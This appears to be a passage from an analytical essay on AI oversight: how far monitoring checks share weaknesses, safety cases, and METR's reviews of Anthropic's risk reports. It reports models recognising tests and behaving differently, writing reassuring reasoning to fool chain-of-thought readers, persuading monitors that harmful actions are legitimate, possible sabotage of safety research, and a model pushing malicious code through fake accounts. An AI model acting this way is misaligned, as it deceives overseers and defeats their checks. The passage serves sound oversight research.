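Pluralists have an alternative, which is to use several partial methods and rely on one to catch what another misses. Suppose a developer looks for hidden faults with a probe, a search of the training data and a set of behavioural tests, and each of these checks misses 20% of faults. If the misses are independent, all three checks miss the same fault with a probability of

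0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

or 0.8%. That is a very good result for three mediocre methods.

Now suppose that in 10% of cases a single shared cause defeats all three checks. To keep each check's overall miss rate at 20%, it must miss one-ninth of the remaining cases, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2. The probability that all three miss a fault is then

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ ≈ 0.101

or 10.1%, more than 12 times as high. Adding a fourth check of the same quality would lower the figure from 0.8% to 0.16% if the checks were independent, but only from 10.1% to 10.01% if they shared this weakness. The developer couldn't tell which situation applied by looking at each check's record, because the individual miss rates are the same in both.

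A model's ability to recognise tests could be a shared cause of this kind. Anthropic looks for it by having an investigator with interpretability tools review transcripts from its automated audits. A judge then scores each transcript for whether the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that influence a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored at least 6 out of 10, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. At that score, evidence from inside the model connects the awareness to something the model did. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. If this awareness made the model behave better, the behavioural tests would be misleading, and so would any probe whose accuracy researchers had measured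 on those tests.

Training can also give two checks the same weakness. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz, lists lapses that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026, including training in which grading put pressure on models' chains of thought. A model that is rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to write reassuring reasoning. If the same grading also rewards good-looking behaviour, a misbehaving model could fool both the people who read its reasoning and the people who watch what it does. They would think that two separate checks had agreed, and would have to know how the model was trained to suspect that the checks might not be independent.

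The direct way for a developer to show that checks are independent is to plant faults in models and count how often every check misses the same fault. Out of 100 planted faults, about one should escape all three checks if they are independent, but about ten if they have the shared weakness above. This is feasible, at least with small models, but it measures independence only for the kinds of fault that researchers know how to plant. A fault like GPT-4o's flattery might leave nothing for a data search to find and also be unlike anything the probe was trained to recognise, so both checks would miss it.

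For natural faults, developers have to reason from how the methods work. They need to know which data each method was built on, what it assumes about the model, and what would make two methods fail together. Knowing how explanations relate in this way is part of what advocates of unification want. Pluralists need it too if they want to multiply the checks' miss rates to estimate how often every check would miss a fault. This doesn't require a single theory, because a good list of what the checks have in common would be enough, and researchers can compile one for each set of checks.

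Anthropic's search for the four cybersecurity incidents shows how an extra route can find what the first one missed. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents. The scan missed a set of transcripts from other tests in which Claude had access. Staff found the fourth incident among these in August, while gathering material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first stage picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, finding the same four incidents and no others as serious. This search was far more thorough than the first, but Claude was judging Claude's conduct, so it would be worth having a different model or a human check a sample of its judgments.

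### Safety cases

Makers of self-driving cars and people responsible for healthcare and high-rise buildings use safety cases, a standard way of combining evidence that a system is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) cites a definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that people can safely use a system for one particular purpose and in one particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the argument, the evidence, the objective and the scope. The scope states the conditions under which the argument is valid, so people who write a safety case have to limit their claims to those conditions.

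The objective of a safety case has to be an outcome, such as "the system is safe enough", rather than a procedure, such as "we tested the system with the best available techniques". This standard is hard for interpretability to meet. A team might report that it searched a model's autoencoder features for signs of deception and found none. To use this result in a safety case, the team would have to argue that a deceptive model would have shown such signs, even though autoencoders leave part of a model's activations unexplained.

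How much interpretability can help justify trust in a model depends on the type of safety argument. In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues distinguished several reasons for thinking an AI system safe, including that it is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, and that it can be trusted even though it could do harm. An argument from inability rests mainly on tests of what the model can do, and methods that explain individual components can help check whether it is hiding abilities. An argument from control can use a probe as one of its monitors if researchers have measured how often the probe fails. An argument from trustworthiness requires the most from interpretability, because the model may recognise tests of good behaviour, which makes the results weak evidence. Researchers would have to find reasons for trust inside the model, and partial explanations of its components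 rarely provide them.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes a safety case as a document that people maintain from the start of development until the system goes out of use. For an AI model, this means deciding after every round of training which evidence still holds. An explanation of a component can't settle this alone, because it describes the parameters as they were before that training.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

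Anthropic has published arguments of this kind since October 2025, when *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of its models' misaligned actions contributing to a catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a much more elaborate case. One of its main claims is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment. Anthropic gives four reasons: its experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce bad models, the way it trained these models, and its assessment of their alignment.

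Anthropic says that two of these reasons make such misalignment "unlikely" and the other two only "somewhat unlikely". The overall claim is stronger than any of them, so its support depends heavily on whether they are independent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the odds of misalignment start at one to one and that each of the four findings is three times as likely if the model is sound. If the findings are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 81, a probability of about 1.2%. If all four reflect one underlying fact, they count as a single finding, and the probability is still 25%. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which could weaken the evidence from both the alignment assessment and the experience with earlier models. Evidence about how the models were trained is less affected by this problem, which is a good reason to include more than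 one kind of explanation.

In October 2026 METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it, but did neither. According to the Japanese news editor 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, the reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of 15 July 2026. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training.

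Limited ability is a sound basis for a bounded claim, because a model that can't carry out a harmful plan can't do so in untested situations either. This holds without explaining the model's aims through its components, data or training. But it stops holding as models become more capable. In its November 2026 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR again agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

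Jurkovic and colleagues found the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. One problem was the benchmark of covert abilities that Anthropic had used to judge whether a model could evade the monitoring of its work inside the company. The reviewers thought it a poor measure of this, since it missed tactics such as persuading a monitor that a harmful action is legitimate. Models used such tactics in later incidents. Some of these incidents also fitted a category that Anthropic had argued was unlikely, serious misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. That casts doubt on both the risk estimate and the reasoning behind it.

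The internal version also contained examples of worrying behaviour and of how the monitoring responded. After seeing these, the reviewers thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, and that models were more likely to sabotage safety research. They recommended publishing four of the items Anthropic had withheld.

Their two main recommendations were to attack the monitoring system end to end to find gaps, and to add a route to harm that the report had left out, in which AI undermines the company's own decisions about safety. The end-to-end attacks would show how often a fault gets past all the monitoring together, which nobody can calculate from separate miss rates. Neither recommendation requires joining component, data and training explanations in one framework.

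METR had found a similar gap between a conclusion and its evidence a few months earlier. In its May review of Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey for its small sample and vague questions, and noted that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests of the model, but would probably have rejected it on the report's evidence alone. Its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on the same model (METR, 2026) also used outside research and METR's own measurements alongside what the company supplied. Evidence from a second organisation is less likely to share the first one's mistakes, though the model may still recognise when either is testing it.

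### Which tasks need which explanations?

Whether overseers need to link explanations depends on what they are trying to do.

| Task | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Detect a known fault | One reliable signal, which overseers keep checking against new cases |
| Predict replies to prompts like those already tested | One explanation, or testing alone |
| Correct a fault in the current model | Often one explanation, or none if developers can restore a sound version |
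| Diagnose why training caused a fault | Linked data, training and component explanations |
| Predict the effect of new training data, or stop a fault from returning | Data explanations linked to components |
| Give assurance that a model is unable to cause a certain harm | Strong evidence about its abilities or about a barrier |
| Give assurance that a model able to cause serious harm won't do so | More than any current method, or set of methods, can supply |

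The middle rows of the table can affect the last one. The UK institute and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because training improved them or because they were more aware of being tested. Researchers can't settle this from a record of what changed in training, because training might have taught the newer models both to behave well and to recognise tests. Measuring the models' awareness isn't enough either, because a model can notice a test and behave well for other reasons. Researchers would need to trace what the new training changed inside the models, then suppress the awareness and see whether the good behaviour remained.

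Even an answer to that question would not assure us about a more capable model. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that researchers have not agreed on how to measure whether more capable models would work against human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on them. Cotra would prefer that outside investigators form hypotheses, look for many kinds of evidence and publish as much of it as possible, rather than verify claims that are still too vague to test.

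Outsiders will need much better access to do this. Since October 2026, six METR employees have had roughly the same access to Anthropic's internal systems as the company's own risk team, and can see how it trains its models and how its safeguards work. They could look for shared weaknesses, such as reasoning that was graded during training, that nobody can find by testing a finished model. Anthropic normally withholds details of the models' architecture, which it considers rarely relevant to assessing risk, but anyone trying to verify an explanation of a component would probably need them.
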